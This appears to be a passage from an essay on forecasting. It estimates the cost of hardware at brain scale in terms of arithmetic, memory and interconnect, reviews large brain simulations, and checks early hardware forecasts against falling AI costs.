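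According to AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015), published estimates of the brain's arithmetic ran from 10¹³·⁵ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s, which cost between $100,000 and $30 quadrillion at 2015 prices. Estimates in traversed edges per second (TEPS) covered a much narrower range, from 18 trillion to 640 trillion TEPS, which cost between $200 million and $7 billion. The highest TEPS estimate was 36 times the lowest, compared with about 300 billion times for arithmetic.

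The price per GTEPS was less certain than this suggests. AI Impacts used $11,000, based on the American supercomputer Sequoia, which cost about $250 million. The same calculation gives about $3,300 for Mira, a smaller machine of the same type, and $51,000 for Japan's K computer. Most of the machine prices came from second-hand sources. (An iPad 3 turned out to cost almost exactly as much per GTEPS as Sequoia.)

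TEPS doesn't measure storage or most of what a neuron does with a signal after it arrives. The prices for TEPS and FLOP/s also can't be added together, because a machine bought for its TEPS already includes arithmetic capacity. The supercomputers that AI Impacts examined typically delivered 1.9 GTEPS per teraflop/s, so a machine that matched the brain in TEPS would also have 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That range is above Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, suggesting that computers of this kind match the brain in arithmetic before they match it in communication.

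AI Impacts assumed that the price of TEPS falls tenfold every four years, the rate it had found for FLOP/s. At that rate, the range would now be about $300,000 to $10 million. If the price halved only every two years, the range would be $4 million to $135 million. The slower rate seems more plausible, since interconnects have improved more slowly than arithmetic.

### Four budgets for one brain

Arithmetic, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and communication can each be priced separately. For a brain with S synapses, b bytes per synapse and a mean firing rate of r signals per second,

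capacity = S × b

bandwidth, reading only active synapses = S × b × r

bandwidth, reading every synapse at each time step = S × b ÷ time step

The light case assumes 10¹⁴ synapses, each stored in one byte and carrying one signal per second. Only active synapses are read. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s then allows ten operations per signal. The communication estimate assumes that 86 billion neurons each send a 5-byte message once a second, and that each message must reach ten other devices.

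The table shows how many devices each budget requires at peak speeds. The GB300s are assumed to exchange data at 50 gigabytes per second, the rate between H100 servers, and each gaming card is assumed to sit in its own PC with 10-gigabit Ethernet. The last row gives the cost of the largest number of devices in each column, including $1,000 per gaming card for the host PC.

| Budget, light case | Requirement | GB300 | RTX 5090 | DGX Spark |
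|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Memory capacity | 100 terabytes | 348 | 3,125 | 782 |
| Memory bandwidth | 100 terabytes/s | 13 | 56 | 367 |
| Communication | 4.3 terabytes/s | 86 | 3,440 | 172 |
| Price | | $14.6 million | $10.3 million | $3.1 million |

Memory capacity determines how many GB300s and DGX Sparks are needed. The number of gaming cards is set by their slow network, which requires slightly more cards than memory capacity does. Memory bandwidth is not the limit for any of them. The 348 GB300s can do 870 times as much arithmetic as the brain needs in this case, so nearly all of that computing power would go unused.

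The GB300 can read its entire memory 28 times per second, the RTX 5090 56 times and the DGX Spark twice. If a program reads each synapse less often than that, capacity is the tighter limit, and otherwise bandwidth is, regardless of S and b.

The result reverses in a heavier case, where each synapse takes 10 bytes (enough for a weight, a delay and the address of the receiving neuron) and the program updates every synapse each millisecond. At ten operations per update, this takes 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the same as Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for neurons exchanging pulses. The simulated brain is spread over many more devices, so each message has to reach 100 of them.

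| Budget, heavier case | Requirement | GB300 | RTX 5090 | DGX Spark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 400 | 4,762 | 8,000 |
| Memory capacity | 1,000 terabytes | 3,473 | 31,250 | 7,813 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1 million terabytes/s | 125,000 | 558,000 | 3.7 million |
| Communication | 43 terabytes/s | 860 | 34,400 | 1,720 |
| Price | | $5.3 billion | $1.7 billion | $14.6 billion |

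Most of the increase comes from reading every synapse at each step. If the program kept the 10-byte synapses but read only the active ones, capacity would again be the limit on GB300s, and the price would be $146 million.

The light case is optimistic in two ways. First, each signal also changes the state of the neuron it reaches, and those neurons are scattered through memory. If every update has to read and rewrite a 64-byte block, memory traffic rises from 100 to more than 12,800 terabytes per second. That would take 1,600 GB300s ($67 million) or 47,000 DGX Sparks ($188 million), so the Spark goes from the cheapest of the three devices to the most expensive.

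Second, the figure of ten destinations per message depends on most connections staying within one device. With 10¹⁴ synapses, each neuron has about 1,160 connections. If these went to random places in the machine, the network alone would require nearly 10,000 GB300s.

Running several copies of the same brain on one cluster could lower the price per copy. If their synapses were identical and never changed, the copies could all use one stored set, much as many conversations share one reading of a language model's weights. Copies that learn would soon need separate sets, because their synapses would change in different ways. The 348 GB300s have enough memory bandwidth for 27 copies in the basic light case, but only enough network bandwidth for four, which works out to about $3.7 million per copy.

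### Brain simulations so far

The largest published simulation supports the idea that memory access limits brain-scale computing more than arithmetic does. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of the LineShine supercomputer. It sustained 24.44 petaflop/s, about 1.1% of those nodes' 64-bit peak. The paper describes delivering signals to neurons as primarily memory-bound, because the program accesses scattered memory locations and does little arithmetic at each one.

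Memory capacity set the minimum machine size for the whole brain at 4,608 nodes, each with 64 gigabytes of HBM and 512 gigabytes of DDR5. Together they hold 2.65 million gigabytes, or about 27 bytes per synapse, though that memory must also hold all the program's other data. At November 2026 retail prices, the DDR5 alone would cost about $50 million.

Feng and colleagues saved memory in two ways. In a test on 144 nodes, leaving out empty entries in the index of connections cut memory use to 65% of the original. Regenerating synapses from random numbers whenever the program needed them, as Izhikevich had done, cut it to 22%. Regeneration works only because the simulated synapses never change and their details are random.

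Communication took as much effort. The average message was 357 bytes, while supercomputer networks typically need packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes to approach full speed, so the program bundled messages and passed them from node to node. Because signals in a brain take time to arrive, the program could also send many of them early, while the processors were still calculating. These methods made the simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it was with standard communication software. But when the group spread half a brain over all 18,432 nodes, efficiency fell to 71% because calculation no longer took long enough to cover the time spent on communication.

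Two earlier simulations balanced size and detail differently. Lu and colleagues (2024) simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,012 graphics processors, and Kuriyama and colleagues (2025) simulated a mouse cortex with far more detailed neurons on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Neurons per node or processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, human brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors | 6.1 million |
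| Kuriyama and colleagues, mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | 62 |
| Feng and colleagues, human brain | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | 4.7 million |

The simulation by Lu and colleagues ran roughly 120 times slower than real time. Even with perfect scaling, it would have needed about 1.7 million graphics processors to run in real time. Feng and colleagues report about 49 minutes of computation for their largest run, but they don't give a figure for its slowdown relative to real time.

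Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) also conclude, in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, that memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth are now the main hardware bottlenecks for emulating mammalian brains. They estimate that emulating a human brain in moderate detail would need a cluster close in size to xAI's Colossus. Colossus reportedly cost $7 billion, which is near the $5.3 billion for GB300s in the heavier case.

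None of these simulations thinks or reproduces a particular person's brain. Feng and colleagues used brain scans to decide how many neurons to put in each region and how strongly to connect the regions, then drew the individual connections at random. Their model does not include learning. Zanichelli and colleagues consider the lack of data a more fundamental problem than hardware, because hardly any datasets combine the wiring and the activity of the same brain.

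### How the early forecasts turned out

The comparison below uses 16-bit peak speeds, which favors the forecasts because most of the forecasters had higher precision in mind.

| Forecast | Arithmetic and budget | Expected | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eder, 2002 | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for $3 million | By about 2006 | 2007–2008 |
| Eder, 2003, high estimate | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for $3 million | 2023 | 2023 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ instructions/s for $1,000 | 2020s | 2017–2025 |
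| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ calculations/s for $1,000 | About 2023 | Not yet, 95 times too expensive in 2025 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, supercomputer trend | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for $1 million | 2019, or 2026 recalculated | Not yet, 10 times too expensive in 2025 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, retail trend | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for $1 million | 2042 | Not yet, ahead of schedule |

In 2023, an H100 cost $30,000 for 990 teraflop/s, almost exactly Eder's high estimate of $30 per teraflop/s. But it has less than a ten-thousandth of the memory he wanted for that speed.

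Moravec's date depends on how his instructions convert to floating-point operations. In *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*, Grace (2015) put 100 million MIPS at about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. $1,000 could buy that much by October 2017. At one operation per instruction, the date moves to January 2025, when the RTX 5090 came out. Either way, his forecast for arithmetic was good. In 64-bit arithmetic, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s still cost $10,000 to $25,000 in 2023, judging by the price of the supercomputer Aurora.

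Kurzweil's forecast was the furthest off. If computing per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ FLOP/s around 2036, about 13 years later than he expected. The hardware for Sandberg and Bostrom's simplest brain model would cost $1 million around 2030. That is between the dates they projected from their two trends, but much closer to the one from the supercomputer trend.

The predicted AI has arrived less reliably than the predicted hardware. Eder expected the Singularity between 2015 and 2030, and the early end of that range was clearly wrong. Moravec expected the hardware to make humanlike robots possible. Kurzweil allowed until 2029 for the software, so his date is still untested. AI systems now do much work that once required people, but in November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of six leading models met the group's standard for an employee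 on real tasks from the group's own work. No human brain emulation exists, but Sandberg and Bostrom forecast only when the hardware for one would be affordable.

Grace also used the forecasts to compare computing with wages, and calculated that 10¹⁸ FLOP/s might cost as little as a $100-an-hour worker by 2027. With GB300s at $2.40 an hour each, it currently costs $960 an hour.

### Does brain-scale hardware predict AI ability?

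Grace thought human-level AI was disproportionately likely to arrive around the time hardware reached human level, even though people disagreed about how much hardware mattered. She added that if the world passed that point uneventfully, hardware could not be overwhelmingly important.

By Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the price of brain-scale computing fell below $1 million in 2012. That August, the PC with four graphics cards on AI Impacts' list of record prices cost 75 cents per gigaflop/s, or $750,000 for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. No human-level AI appeared in the following decade. A defender of brain-based forecasts could reply that arithmetic was the wrong measure. The light case's 348 GB300s still cost well over $1 million, so if memory capacity is the right measure, the forecasts haven't been tested yet.

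A stronger objection is that the cost of a fixed level of AI ability is falling much faster than the cost of hardware. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year, halving every 3.2 months. In January 2025, a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for 0.04 cents per question.

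Better hardware explains only a small part of the 725-fold fall in the GPQA cost over 18 months. At Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year, chips became about 1.8 times as cost-effective in that time. If the amount of hardware needed for a given ability can fall this quickly, there is no fixed price of computing at which that ability becomes available.

Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on one consumer graphics processor trail the leading models by a year or less on several benchmarks. An RTX 5090 has less than a three-thousandth of the 100 terabytes of memory in the light case. The abilities these benchmarks measure evidently don't need brain-scale memory, though people can do many things the benchmarks don't test.

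Shrinking margins or subsidies from investors may account for part of the 13-fold fall in price. The decline slows with time, from 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest this is because companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress*. Using prices from April 2024 to October 2025, they estimated that the cost of running a benchmark at a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at open-weight models, because any company can run these and competition should keep margins low. After they divided out the fall in hardware prices, a decline of about threefold a year remained, which they attribute to better algorithms. At that rate, the cost halves every 7.6 months, compared with 20 months for Epoch AI's hardware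 trend.

The same study contains some of the best evidence that hardware matters. Reaching a given score became much cheaper, but the cost of running the benchmarks on the models of the day stayed flat or rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. New abilities have tended to appear first on expensive hardware and become cheap later.

AI progress also depends on hardware for training. Carlsmith's estimates are for running a brain-like system, and he notes that training one takes far more computing. Classifying a picture with one image-recognition network took about 10¹⁰ operations, while training the network took about 10¹⁹. A computer with his 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need about 16,000 years to do the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4. Thirty years of human experience at the same rate comes to about 10²⁴ operations, a five-hundredth of Grok 4's total. Affordable brain-scale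 hardware may therefore help forecasters estimate when somebody can run a humanlike AI, but it is little help in estimating when somebody can afford to create one.

The evidence supports only a limited role for brain-based forecasts. Moravec and Eder predicted the price of arithmetic well, and today's AI runs on chips within Carlsmith's range. But their forecasts couldn't be used to predict which abilities AI would gain first, and better software has reduced the hardware needed for particular tasks by a much larger factor than chips improve in a few years.

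### When brain-scale hardware might become affordable

The table projects when a fixed amount of hardware will cost $1 million, starting from the GB300 prices above and counting from the beginning of 2027. It assumes that the price halves every 1.2 years (AI Impacts' older rate for computing), 1.7 years (Epoch AI's rate since 2023) or 7 years (the rate for retail DRAM capacity between 2002 and 2026).

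| Case | Price now | Halvings needed | 1.2 years | 1.7 years | 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, arithmetic only | $42,000 | None | Already affordable | Already affordable | Already affordable |
| Light case | $14.6 million | 3.9 | 2031 | 2033 | 2054 |
| 10 bytes per synapse, active synapses only | $146 million | 7.2 | 2035 | 2039 | 2077 |
| 10 bytes per synapse, all synapses every millisecond | $5.3 billion | 12.4 | 2041 | 2048 | 2113 |

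Moravec's $1,000 budget would add ten halvings to each of the last three rows, or 12, 17 and 70 years.

The first two halving times describe arithmetic, so they are probably too optimistic for the cases limited by memory. The last case depends on bandwidth, and bandwidth per dollar on Nvidia's data-center chips has grown only 5–8% a year. At that rate it doubles every 9 to 14 years, which would push the date beyond 2130. The 7-year rate may be too pessimistic for capacity because the period it covers ends during a severe memory shortage. If DRAM prices returned to their pre-shortage level, the cost of memory would fall by nearly two halvings.

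Epoch AI has built an index of how well hardware runs AI models, which takes into account memory and communication between chips. By this measure, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. This shows that chipmakers are putting more into memory and networks. But the index tracks total capacity rather than capacity per dollar, so we can't tell from it whether a brain-sized machine is getting cheaper.

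A project that needs only a brain's abilities might have a much shorter wait. The light case costs about $835 an hour on GB300s. At Epoch AI's rate of hardware progress, that price would take just over five years to fall to $100 an hour. An AI system that started at the same price and became cheaper at the rate Roodman and Bye found would reach that level in about ten months.
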